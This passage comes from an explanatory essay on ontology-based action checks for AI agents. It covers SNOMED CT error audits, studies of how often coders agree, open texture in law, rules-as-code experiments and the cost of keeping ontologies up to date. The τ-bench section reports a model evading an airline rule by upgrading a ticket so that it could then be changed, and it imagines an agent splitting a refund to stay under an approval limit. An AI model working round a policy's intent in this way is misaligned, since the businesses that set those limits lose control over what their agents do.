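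Wei and Bodenreider examined two content errors in detail. In one, SNOMED CT listed "specimen obtained by amputation" and "surgical excision sample" side by side, although an expert judged the amputation specimen to be a kind of surgical excision sample. The classifier could not infer this because nobody had recorded that amputation is a kind of excision. When the researchers added that link, the classifier placed the specimens correctly. In the other, "leukocyte specimen" and "white blood cell sample" meant the same thing, but the classifier could not infer that they were equivalent because the editors had fully defined only one of them.

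To look for such errors systematically, Cui, Zhu and colleagues, in *Mining non-lattice subgraphs for detecting missing hierarchical relations and concepts*, searched the September 2015 US edition for places where two concepts had several closest common ancestors or descendants instead of one. This often indicates a missing link. For example, two forms of irritable bowel syndrome came under both "irritable bowel syndrome" and "disorder of colon", because nobody had recorded the syndrome itself as a disorder of the colon. The researchers then used the concepts' names to narrow the search, since "chronic duodenal ulcer", for instance, is probably a kind of "duodenal ulcer". They selected the sample as follows:

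| Stage | Parts of the hierarchy remaining |
|---|---|
| Two concepts with several closest common ancestors or descendants | 171,011 |
| Names match one of four patterns that suggest an error | 6,801 |
| Contains only four to six concepts | 2,046 |
| Concerns clinical findings or procedures | 1,300 |
| Random sample | 100 |
| Kept for detailed review | 59 |
| Experts confirmed an error | 59 |

The last two rows describe selected cases, not SNOMED CT as a whole. One of the researchers chose the 59 cases from the random sample of 100, leaving out complicated cases and those where SNOMED CT's maintainers were unlikely to accept the proposed correction. Two clinical experts, who were also co-authors, then reviewed the cases along with the suggested corrections. At least 59 of the 100 cases contained an error, which suggests about 770 or more among the 1,300. Nobody reviewed a sample of the parts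 that looked sound, so the audit can't provide an error rate for the whole terminology.

Of the 61 corrections that the experts verified, 59 added a missing "is a" link and two added a missing concept. Such gaps affect searches of patient records. SNOMED CT did not classify squamous cell carcinoma of the skin as a malignant epithelial tumour of the skin, so a researcher searching for patients with the broader condition would have missed those with the carcinoma.

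*A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports a much more recent audit of 58 concepts for computed tomography scans in the May 2025 Canadian edition. Lee reviewed the concepts alone and found at least one potential issue in 38. He recorded omissions, incomplete entries and departures from the usual wording or editorial rules, but no incorrect statements. In 28 cases the problem was whether the editors had marked a concept as fully defined, which is the kind of error that hid the duplicate white blood cell sample. Both audits show that content errors can persist in a terminology whose classifier reports no problems. They can't show whether SNOMED CT improved over the decade, because they chose their concepts differently and the second covered a small part of one national edition.

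An action check has the same weakness. Suppose the shop adds a tool for partial refunds, and somebody classifies it as a price adjustment but forgets to classify it as a refund too. If the agent may make price adjustments without approval, it can now refund $400 on a $450 coat. The reasoner reports no error, because the axioms don't contradict each other.

### What the proposed remedies leave behind

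The shop could make contradictions less dangerous in several ways. It could use a weaker logic with a complete checker, which always finds a contradiction if there is one. It could use a deny-overrides rule to settle conflicts between permissions and prohibitions. Or it could use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. The table shows how each remedy, used alone, handles four errors.

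| Error | Complete checker | Deny overrides, with a classical reasoner | Paraconsistent logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| R19 is both permitted and forbidden | Reports it | Refuses R19 | Keeps the conflict to R19 |
| A clerk records refund R17 as an order | Reports it | Can block every action | Keeps the conflict to R17 |
| Somebody types the limit as $2,000 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Nobody classifies partial refunds as refunds | No effect | No effect | No effect |

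Complete checkers are practical even for large ontologies. Wei and Bodenreider's classifier processed all of SNOMED CT in about 17 minutes on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory, so the shop could check its few axioms after every change. The language must still be able to express that two classes have no members in common, as OWL 2 EL can. Such axioms are worth adding because they turn some content errors into contradictions that a reasoner can report. A reasoner can detect the clerk's mistake only because the shop specified that nothing is both a payment and an order. A checker can't determine how to repair a conflict, so somebody at the shop has to choose whether large goodwill refunds need approval.

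Under deny overrides, that choice is automatic. The shop drops the axiom that nothing is both permitted and forbidden, and the check blocks any action that is both. This is safe for R19, but it removes the warning that the rules conflict. If the manager who wrote the goodwill rule meant it to cover refunds of $250, the agent will keep refusing them until somebody complains.

The rule also can't repair a contradiction in the facts. Once a clerk has recorded R17 as an order, a classical reasoner can prove that every action is both permitted and forbidden. If the check accepts these proofs, deny overrides blocks every action, which is still better than letting the agent delete accounts.

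Paraconsistent logics prevent a contradiction from spreading. In a well-known one, proposed for computers by the philosopher Nuel Belnap in the 1970s, a statement can be true, false, both or neither. Step 5 of the derivation then fails, because "R19 is forbidden" can be both true and false, so its being false no longer proves the other half of the "or" statement. The same step also fails in harmless cases. From "the customer paid by card or by voucher" and "the customer did not pay by card", a program could no longer conclude that the customer paid by voucher. R19 also remains both permitted and forbidden, so the check still needs a rule such as deny overrides to reach a decision.

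A classical prover can provide some of the same protection if the check inspects its proofs. To prove that an action is permitted, the prover assumes that it is not and looks for a contradiction. Pease and Schulz explain that if the contradiction doesn't depend on this assumption, the axioms themselves are inconsistent and the proof is worthless. The check could then hold the request to delete the accounts. It would not stop R19 this way, because the goodwill rule provides a proof that R19 is permitted, and that proof would pass this inspection. The check would have to test separately whether R19 is forbidden.

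None of these methods finds the mistyped limit or the misclassified tool. To find these errors, the shop needs to compare the ontology's conclusions with answers it already knows. Álvez and colleagues use a version of this comparison in which a prover tries to derive statements that should not follow, such as "some herbivores eat animals". The shop could test whether its ontology permits an unapproved refund of a given amount. If the limit was mistyped as $2,000 instead of $200, a test with a $5,000 refund would pass, and only an amount between $200 and $2,000 would reveal the error.

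## Disputed cases and disagreement about terms

The shop can test its ontology against known answers only if people agree on those answers. Suppose the agent writes to a customer that the shop "will make this right". Two managers can agree on what a promise is and still disagree about whether this email contains one. That disagreement is about classification, and they might settle it by reading the rest of the correspondence. They can also agree on every detail of a store credit and disagree about whether the rule on refunds covers it. More reading won't settle that disagreement, because the shop has to decide what its rule means.

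### How often people choose the same class

Medicine has the best data on classification, because researchers have repeatedly asked several people to assign SNOMED CT codes to the same descriptions. In *Reliability of SNOMED-CT Coding by Three Physicians Using Two Terminology Browsers* (2006), Chiang, Hwang and colleagues gave three physicians 242 concepts from five published eye cases. All three chose the same code for 44% of the concepts with one search program and for 53% with another. When a single physician coded the same concept with both programs, the codes differed up to 55% of the time, so some of the variation came from the software rather than from differences of medical opinion.

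*Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (Andrews, Richesson and Krischer, 2007) compared how three professional coding companies coded the same 319 questions and answers from 15 studies of rare diseases. It found no significant agreement among the companies, even with a very liberal definition of agreement.

Much of the disagreement in such studies seems to come from mistakes. Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, compared the codes chosen by two medically trained annotators with a reference that two coding experts had prepared. The annotators chose the same codes for 67 of 231 passages. The researchers attributed 156 of the departures from the reference to human problems such as carelessness or missing knowledge, 38 to gaps in the guidelines, and 22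 to the ontology. In one mistake, an annotator coded "MVT" as a multivitamin when it stood for three cancer drugs. The researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators, so these counts are approximate.

A different terminology would probably not have helped. Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On English texts, the strict score was 0.37 with SNOMED CT and 0.36 with a collection of other terminologies, both well below the usual standard of 0.8. The researchers had expected annotators to agree more with fewer concepts to choose from, but their data neither confirmed this nor ruled it out. The shop has far fewer classes than any of these terminologies, which may help, but a short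 list may not be enough to ensure agreement.

Written rules seem to help coders agree. Vikström, Skånér and colleagues (2007), in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, matched 972 diagnosis categories to SNOMED CT in three batches. Two of the researchers coded independently and agreed on new rules between batches. They chose the same concept for 69% of the first batch and 83% of the third. The first batch had more categories that combine several diagnoses, which are harder to match, but this explains only about one percentage point of the difference. A newcomer who had only read the rules might do worse than the people who wrote them.

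Agreement was only 23% for categories about contact with health services. One of these was a person consulting someone for an explanation of test results, which left unclear whether the category referred to a person, a patient or a visit. Such categories are more like an agent's actions than diseases are, because they describe what people do and why. The higher figures for diseases may therefore overstate how much agreement to expect in the shop.

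A more recent study suggests many disagreements are small. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), two rheumatologists used a written guideline to code diagnoses from hospital letters. Their codes matched exactly 73% of the time, and 95% of their answers were within three steps of each other in the hierarchy on average. A panel of clinicians rated 98% of the codes it reviewed as good or acceptable, although the panel included both coders.

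Small differences matter more in an action check, because mistaking a refund for a price adjustment can let the refund go through without approval. Even in the hospital study, a code's distance from the correct one was an imperfect guide to harm. The panel rejected "disorder of colon" as a code for mild colitis, though it was one step from the correct code.

### One email under many descriptions

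Some acts are hard to classify because many descriptions are true of them. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm, works the pump, fills the cistern and poisons the people inside. On her account, he performs one action with four true descriptions. Donald Davidson gave a similar example in 1963, in which someone flips a switch, turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Alvin Goldman later argued that the descriptions in such cases refer to distinct acts, each done by means of another. An ontology can use either view, but a check on what an agent may do has to cover the poisoning as well as the pumping.

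Suppose the shop's agent sends this email about a torn coat: "Sorry it arrived damaged. You'll have your $240 back by Friday, and please keep the coat." The tool call contains only an address and some text, but at least five descriptions of it could matter to the shop.

| True description | Rule the shop might have |
|---|---|
| Sending an email to a customer | Allowed |
| Admitting that the coat arrived damaged | Somebody must look at photographs first |
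| Promising a refund of $240 | A manager must approve it |
| Giving away a coat | Only a manager may do this |
| Revealing what somebody ordered | Only the person who placed the order may know |

OWL lets one email belong to all five classes, so the descriptions don't contradict each other. Under deny overrides, the lack of approval for the $240 would be enough to block the email. But the check must first identify the email as one that needs that approval. The tool's name shows only that the agent is sending an email, and a check that assigned each call to a single class would probably stop there and allow it. Adding a class for promises, which the shop's ontology lacked, helps only if a program can recognise promises in ordinary prose.

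Other descriptions depend on facts outside the email, as with Davidson's prowler. If the coat was a surprise present and the customer's wife reads the same inbox, the agent has also spoiled the surprise, which no check could detect from the call.

The rheumatologists had trouble with multiple meanings too. They agreed exactly on 82% of the descriptions for which each gave a single code, but on only 8% of the rest. The 8% is low partly because of how Del-Pinto and colleagues divided the cases. If one clinician listed two diagnoses and the other listed one, the case went into the second group and could not be an exact match. But deciding how many things a text reports is still part of the task, and a program that checks emails has to do it for every message.

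### What counts as a vehicle

People can agree on every description of an act and still disagree about whether a rule covers it. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. More facts about roller skates would not settle the question. General terms like "vehicle" have a core of clear cases and a fringe of cases on which competent speakers differ. Hart called this feature *open texture* in *The Concept of Law* (1961), taking the expression from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

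Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't prevent this. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't fully settled their aims for the cases they didn't foresee. Store credit illustrates both. If the managers wrote the refund rule to protect the shop's cash, store credit need not count as a refund, because no money leaves the shop. If they wrote it to prevent fraud, store credit should count, because a fraudster can spend it. Managers who wrote the rule before the shop offered store credit may never have chosen between these aims.

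In the same year, Lon Fuller replied to Hart that even clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the rule would stop a group of patriots from putting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but banning it seems pointless. A defender of rules can answer that the ban does cover the truck, and that the park's managers should add an exception if they dislike the result. Frederick Schauer has argued along these lines, partly because people can't rely on a rule if officials set it aside whenever it seems to serve no purpose. An action check applies rules in the way Schauer defends, blocking every call that belongs to a forbidden class even when doing so doesn't serve the rule's purpose.

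### Turning laws into code

Programmers can disagree about how to formalise even a speed limit, which looks like the easiest kind of law to formalise because the speed and the limit are both numbers. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the same data to 52 programmers, who each wrote a program to issue mock tickets. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports.

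The programmers had to make choices that the law left open, such as whether a series of readings above the limit was one offence or many, and how much tolerance to allow. Police officers usually ignore the first 5 to 10 miles per hour above the limit, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The car also went over the limit on hills when the driver set the cruise control exactly to the limit.

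The programmers were computer science students without legal training, and they had two weeks for the assignment. Some were told to implement the letter of the law. Others received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed, and their programs still differed, but less. The shop's rule leaves a programmer with a similar choice. If the agent pays back $120 twice for the same coat, the programmer has to decide whether that is one refund or two.

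Legal training does not remove the problem. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, asked three legally trained research assistants to turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act into rules in a logic of obligations and permissions. In the first week, each worked alone on four sections that allow limited copying for purposes such as research or satire. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, and then worked alone on three other sections. The researchers measured the similarity between two coders as

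$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(|A| + |B|)}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of terms that the two coders used, or the sets of rules that they wrote. They repeated the measurement after a clean-up that standardised names and corrected faulty rules. The table gives the average over the three pairs of coders.

| | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
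| Shared terms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Shared rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Shared rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The coders shared more terms in the second week, which is unsurprising because they had the agreed list in front of them. It is more striking that they used these terms to write different rules, with fewer than two-fifths matching even after the clean-up. The experiment can't show exactly how much the meeting helped, because the two weeks covered different sections, and three coders are too few to generalise from.

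The measure also overstates the disagreement, because it compares the wording of the rules and not their consequences. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule while another splits it into two. The measure counts these as different even though they always give the same answer.

Some of the differences affected the meaning. The Act lists five matters that a person "shall" consider when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, while the third wrote them as ordinary statements, so a program using the third version could not report that someone had neglected a duty. One coder also combined "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately.

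Mistakes of this kind can be very expensive when a government applies them automatically. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, in which encoded legal errors led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of debts that welfare recipients did not owe. The resulting settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion. Partly because of such problems, researchers have begun to question whether to translate law literally into code, as *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) explains.

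### The dispute over Basic Formal Ontology

Ontologists disagree even about the most general terms. A top-level ontology supplies categories, such as *object* and *process*, that other people use to build ontologies of particular subjects. The philosopher Barry Smith and his colleagues based one of the best-known, Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), on a position they call realism. They hold that a class should represent a kind of thing that exists, as far as science can tell, not a concept in somebody's mind.

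Smith and Werner Ceusters defended this approach in *Ontological Realism* (2010). Concepts vary from one team to another, but every team studies the same world and can use it as a common standard for correcting and combining their work. Realism also encourages people to separate things from records of them. A patient can have a disease that hasn't been diagnosed, or be diagnosed with a disease they don't have. The shop needs a similar distinction because it may have a record of a refund that never happened because the bank rejected the payment.

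Gary Merrill replied in *Ontological Realism: Methodology or Misdirection?* (2010) that realist philosophy contributes little to the practical work, because ontologists can respect scientific evidence and keep diseases apart from diagnoses without taking a position on whether universals exist. In the same year, Phillip Lord and Robert Stevens argued in *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* that BFO's kind of realism can make an ontology more complicated without making it more useful to scientists. DOLCE, another top-level ontology, instead aims to capture the categories behind ordinary language and common sense. The International Organization for Standardization has published BFO and DOLCE as separate parts of the same standard, without choosing between them.

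Realism is awkward for an action check because the check evaluates actions before they happen. If the check rejects R18, the $250 refund with no recorded approval, then no refund takes place. A strict realist would say that R18 was never a refund, so a rule about refunds has nothing to apply to. The shop can avoid this by writing its rule about requests, which exist whether or not anyone grants them. This makes the rule slightly more complicated but more accurate.

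BFO's categories can be useful even to someone who rejects the philosophy behind them. BFO separates things that persist through time, such as a coat, from things that unfold in time, such as a delivery. The word "approval" could mean the manager's act of approving or the permission that lasts afterwards. Suppose a manager approves R18 at ten o'clock and withdraws the approval at eleven. The act still took place, but the permission has ended. The agent could therefore pay R18 at noon under a rule that requires the act, but not under one that requires a current permission.

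The main argument for realism is much weaker for the shop than for biology. Scientists who disagree about a disease can study more patients, but no experiment can determine whether store credit is a refund. The shop's owner can decide that, and another shop could reasonably decide differently.

### Writing more definitions

The shop could try to prevent disputes by defining its terms more carefully, but the coding studies suggest that this would prevent only some of them. Agreement in the Swedish study rose as the coders added rules, but the gain from the second batch to the third was not statistically significant. The rheumatologists had a written guideline and still chose different codes about a quarter of the time.

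Hart's argument explains why more definitions eventually stop helping. The words in a definition have an open texture too. The shop could define a refund as any transfer of value to a customer because of a problem with an order. This covers store credit, but it becomes unclear whether free repairs, replacement coats and cancelled delivery charges also count as refunds.

Definitions work better if the shop is willing to draw an arbitrary line. A refund of $201 is hardly riskier than one of $200, but everyone can apply a $200 limit in the same way. Similarly, the shop could define a refund as any payment through its refund tool or its store-credit tool. A program can check this definition reliably, but it excludes some cases the shop cares about, such as promises made by email.

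Discussion can also produce agreement. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders initially matched only 47% of 187 nursing concepts the same way, but reached 100% agreement after comparing their answers and seeking a consensus. This settles the cases they discussed, but doesn't show they would agree on the next ones. The shop could record each decision and show it to whoever handles a similar case.

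Some evidence suggests that such reminders work. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018) found that six medical experts agreed more often when software suggested codes to them. But people who follow the same suggestion will agree even when it is wrong, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that the coding became more accurate.

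### Passing unclear cases to a person

Escalation means the check passes a decision to a person when the rules do not settle it. The copyright coders prepared for this by putting an asterisk beside terms that need human interpretation, such as "sufficient acknowledgement" of a work. Witt and colleagues argue that some questions can't be answered in advance because they depend on the facts of each case.

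Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, give a more general reason to keep people involved. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would sometimes be lenient, so perfect automated enforcement may produce results that nobody wanted. The article proposes that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should preserve or add human judgement at another. For the shop, this could mean checking every refund automatically but letting customers appeal to a manager. Appeals correct wrong refusals but not wrong payments, because a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to complain.

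Escalation works only if the check can detect unclear cases. An asterisk marks a term already known to be difficult, but a new kind of case can fall under a term that has never been difficult before. Another option is to have two programs classify each call independently and escalate whenever their classifications differ.

The 231 clinical passages give a rough idea of how this check might perform. If the two annotators had been the programs, the check would have escalated the 164 passages on which they differed, or 71%. It would have accepted the other 67, but the experts' reference had different codes for 17 of these, or about a quarter. The shop should do much better with a dozen familiar classes. Still, two classifiers can make the same mistake, especially if they are copies of the same language model.

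Managers can also disagree with each other. If one allows store credit without approval and another does not, the outcome depends on who is on duty. The shop's owner can answer a hypothetical question and add the answer to the rules the same afternoon, whereas Australian courts can't advise on what a statute means before a real dispute arises.

### Leaving unclear cases to the model

The shop could also let the model use its own judgement. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the character and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have, and explains why it generally prefers judgement to strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can lead to bad outcomes where they don't serve their purpose.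 Hart and Fuller had raised much the same concerns about law.

Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it a broader and worse lesson. For example, developers might train a model to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might then come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping.

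Anthropic still sets a few absolute prohibitions. It considers firm rules most appropriate when errors would be very serious, when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. Large refunds arguably meet the last condition, because customers can gain money by persuading the agent to make an exception. The shop can more safely leave the wording of an apology to the model, since it doesn't create that incentive.

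Simulated customer service provides some evidence of how well models follow written policies. In τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024, an agent helps customers of a shop and an airline while following each company's policy. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but when each task was tried eight times, it completed fewer than 25% of them every time. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 89% of the shop's tasks in a revised version of the test, and the models of late 2026 are probably more reliable still. These scores count all kinds of mistakes, so they don't show how often a model broke the policy.

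One of the failures that Anthropic described was a disputed case. The airline's policy did not allow changes to a basic economy ticket, and the test's expected response was to refuse a customer who wanted one. Claude noticed that the policy did allow the customer to upgrade to a better cabin, where tickets could be changed, and proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing it. The test scored this as a failure, but Anthropic called the solution legitimate. The airline might have been happy to sell the upgrade, or it might have considered this an evasion of its rule. An agent that reasons the same way about the shop's policy might split a $240 refund into two payments of $120.

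Models also disagree about what a policy requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three leading models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its own models. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers designed their questions to force a choice between competing values, so agreement on routine questions would presumably be higher, but escalation and judgement are meant for cases that are not routine.

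If the shop leaves such cases to a model, it will always get an answer, but the answer may change when the shop switches to a newer model. The shop can limit the consequences by using the model only to classify the text and fixed rules to decide what follows. For the email about the torn coat, the model would classify the text as a promise of $240, and the rule on large refunds would hold the email until a manager approved it. An ontology-based check that uses a model for grounding already works this way. The result still depends on whether the model classifies "we will make this right" as a promise. If it doesn't, the rule on large refunds never applies.

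## The cost of keeping an ontology current

Suppose the shop has decided what counts as a refund, and its ontology is correct on the day the agent starts work. The refund tool takes amounts in cents, so the action check divides by 100 before it applies the $200 limit. Six months later, the tool's supplier releases a version that takes dollars. The agent requests a refund of 250, the check converts this to $2.50, and the tool pays $250 without a manager's approval. Every axiom is still true, but the conversion that connects the tool to the ontology is out of date.

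The shop builds its ontology once but has to maintain it for as long as the agent runs. Maintenance means adding, retiring and redefining terms, and repairing whatever depends on them, such as the conversion from cents. If a share $p$ of the ontology changes each month, and revising an entry takes as long as writing it did, total spending on maintenance overtakes the cost of building after $1/p$ months, or 20 months at 5% a month.

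### A month of changes to SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT's monthly international release for November 2026 came out on 30 October (National Library of Medicine, 2026). The June release added 827 concepts to the existing 360,000 or so, an increase of about 0.2% (SNOMED International, *International Edition Traceability matrix (July 2026)*, 2026).

New concepts are only part of the work. The release notes in SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) include all four kinds of upkeep:

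| Kind of upkeep | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| New terms | Bands on chromosomes, which editors will use to record where genes are |
| Retired terms | Eleven concepts for patients who are waiting for a procedure |
| Changed names and definitions | Full names with "ethanol" for concepts that involve alcohol, and fuller definitions of eight measurements, such as blood viscosity |
| Repairs to things that depend on the terms | 84 new, 58 updated and 54 retired concepts in the map to ICD-10 |

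ICD-10 is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which governments use for statistics. The map translates SNOMED CT codes into ICD-10 codes, so changing a SNOMED CT concept can require changing the map. In June, the editors added or updated 321 map records and withdrew 285.

A purely technical change can also make work for users. In July 2026, SNOMED International raised the maximum length of a concept's name from 255 characters to 4,096, mainly to allow for long names of medicines. It warned that this could disrupt systems with a fixed limit built in.

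Other changes start outside the organisation. SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* include a plan to revise a group of tumour concepts to match a new edition of the World Health Organization's tumour classification. The editors can choose when to make this revision, but they can't prevent pathologists from adopting the new categories.

National versions then need their own upkeep. The September 2026 US edition added 286 American concepts and mapped more than 142,000 concepts to the American version of ICD-10, according to the National Library of Medicine (2026). This edition uses the international content from July, and the next is due in March. By then, a hospital that relies on the US edition alone will be using international content that is eight months old.

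### The Gene Ontology and its annotations

The Gene Ontology has shrunk from about 45,000 terms in 2018 to 38,263 now, because its editors have retired or merged terms faster than they have added new ones. The net loss averages about 70 terms a month, and the number of individual changes must be higher. New releases come out several times a year.

The ontology has 14.7 million annotations, which link its terms to particular gene products, so an average of about 380 annotations depend on each term. When the editors retire a term, they can name a replacement, and software can then update many of the annotations automatically. But if the old term could correspond to either of two new ones, a curator may have to go back to the evidence for each annotation.

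Users can get worse results when an ontology falls out of date. *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis* (Wadi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) surveyed about 3,900 publications that used software to find biological patterns in lists of genes. It found that 67% cited outdated software, which detected only 26% of the processes and pathways that current data revealed. The old software still ran and produced results, so its users had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

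### Who pays for the upkeep

SNOMED International had an income of $13.2 million in 2023 and spent about $13.8 million, according to its *2023 annual report*. Its 48 members are government agencies or government-approved bodies. SNOMED International's *2025 Membership Joining Fee* lists fees of $113 for Dominica, $321,967 for Brazil and $2,538,817 for China.

The 2023 spending comes to roughly $38 per concept, or about 80 cents per concept for each member. These figures include spending on courses, conferences and software, so they overstate the cost of upkeep in that respect. But they leave out what governments spend on their national editions and what hospitals spend on updating their systems.

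The US National Human Genome Research Institute is the main funder of the Gene Ontology's core project, and the ontology is free for anyone to use. Many of the curators who write annotations work for databases about particular species, which have their own grants, so the total cost is hard to calculate. This also makes the work vulnerable to cuts in those grants. FlyBase, the fruit fly database, lost much of its funding in 2025 when the US government terminated grants to Harvard.

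Both ontologies have lasted for more than twenty years despite their cost, probably because many organisations need the same descriptions. Once an editor has corrected the definition of a tumour in SNOMED CT, every hospital that uses it can benefit. No single hospital could afford to do all this work for itself. At its 2023 rate, SNOMED International would spend $200 million, the estimated cost of Cyc, in under 15 years.

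The editors can also leave subjects out. They retired the eleven concepts for waiting patients because they consider such administrative matters outside the scope of the international edition. The shop has less freedom to do this. If its agent can put a customer on a waiting list, the shop has to either give the action check a rule about waiting lists or take that ability away from the agent.

Two successful ontologies show that a large ontology can stay in use for decades if somebody keeps paying for it. They don't prove that shared benefit and a limited subject are enough, since other projects may have had both and still run out of money. The shop can't share most of its costs, because no other company needs the same rule about managers, but it could share the cost of describing the tools. The supplier of a refund tool could publish a description of what the tool does, and every shop that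 uses it could add its own rules.

### When the agent's tools change

An agent's ontology has to follow changes in software and company policy, which can be much faster than changes in medicine. If a company has $N$ tools, a share $p$ of them change each month, and each change takes an expert $h$ hours to review, the monthly work is

$$\text{hours per month} = N \times p \times h$$

With 200 tools, 5% changing each month and two hours per review, this gives 10 changes and 20 hours of work. These numbers are assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them:

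| Tools | Share changed each month | Hours per change | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the shop's agent) | 5% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 5% | 2 | 20 |
| 200 | 20% | 2 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 2 | 200 |

Twenty hours a month is affordable. At $100 an hour, it would cost $24,000 a year, or $120 per tool, and a single company has to pay all of it. With 2,000 tools, the work would take more than one full-time employee.

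The formula leaves out delays, which may matter more than the hours. If each of the 10 monthly changes waits half a month for review, the ontology is out of date for five tools on average, or 2.5% of the total. If each step of a task used a tool at random, only about 60% of 20-step tasks would avoid the outdated ones. With a one-day wait, about 97% would. Real tasks tend to use the same few tools repeatedly, so the true figures could differ a lot. But the company probably needs somebody to spend an hour on reviews every working day rather than 20 hours at the end of the month.

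The check could hold every call to a changed tool until somebody has reviewed it. Software can detect most changes by comparing the tool's description with the previous version. The hold would have stopped the $250 refund if the supplier had updated the description to mention dollars, but not if the description had just called the argument "amount" both before and after the change.

Changes in policy vary more in difficulty. If the shop raises its limit from $200 to $250, an editor can change the definition of a large refund, and the change will apply to every rule that uses the term. If the shop instead starts selling other companies' goods through its website, somebody may need more than two hours to decide who approves a refund on a coat the shop never owned, and whether the $200 limit applies to the shop's money or the seller's.

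### How well models build ontologies

AI might do most of the work of updating an ontology. Models can already write axioms, code and proofs, so each change could take well under two hours. This is probably the best answer to concerns about upkeep, because the older ontologies relied on expensive experts who wrote nearly everything by hand.

Studies comparing models with people have had mixed results, which Sterling reconciles by noting that models did worse than people at creating ontologies but better at reasoning over existing ones. The second finding comes from OntoURL, a 2025 benchmark that tested 20 open models on questions drawn from 40 ontologies. But *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview significantly outperformed novice ontology engineers at creating ontologies, although it still made common mistakes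 and its quality varied. Both studies used models that were old by late 2026, so current models may well have closed some of the gap with experts.

Sterling argues that a model's success depends on how thoroughly people have already documented the subject. When researchers gave models well-structured gibberish, the models couldn't build an ontology from it. This suggests a model would do well with a term like "refund", which millions of documents explain. It would have more trouble with a term that only the shop's employees use, unless somebody had written down what it means.

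In Sterling's method, an expert writes the ontology, a model turns it into roles for agents and rules for the system to enforce, and the expert corrects the ontology after seeing how the system behaves. Sterling has used the method successfully in seven domains, which he acknowledges is a small sample. He does not report how many hours it saved.

### How SecureGARD accepts a new axiom

SecureGARD, the action check that Xiong and colleagues built, lets a model propose changes to the ontology but not make them. The process runs before the agent goes into use:

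1. The system collects records of training tasks and discards failures caused by bad planning, broken tools or unreliable results. Only failures that suggest a gap or mistake in the ontology remain.
2. GPT-4o reads summaries of this evidence and proposes axioms. It can use only the existing classes and the four relations between actions and states, such as "requires" and "establishes".
3. Each proposal needs support from several independent tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task count only once.
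4. A reasoner called HermiT checks that the revised ontology is consistent. The ontology must also still entail a protected set of earlier conclusions.
5. The system compares the proposal with validation tasks that the model has not seen. These can veto an axiom but can't count in its favour.

Let $\mathcal{T}_\Delta$ be the schema after a proposed edit $\Delta$, $\mathcal{F}$ the training evidence, $\mathcal{P}$ the protected conclusions, and $\mathcal{V}$ the validation evidence. The system may accept the edit only if

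$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{Supported}(\Delta, \mathcal{F}), \quad \mathrm{Consistent}(\mathcal{T}_\Delta),\\
&\mathcal{T}_\Delta \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } \varphi \in \mathcal{P}, \quad \mathrm{Compatible}(\mathcal{T}_\Delta, \mathcal{V})
\end{aligned}$$

If several edits pass, the system chooses one that adds and removes the fewest axioms. No edit can widen the agent's authority, because the limits on that authority are outside the part of the system that the process may change.

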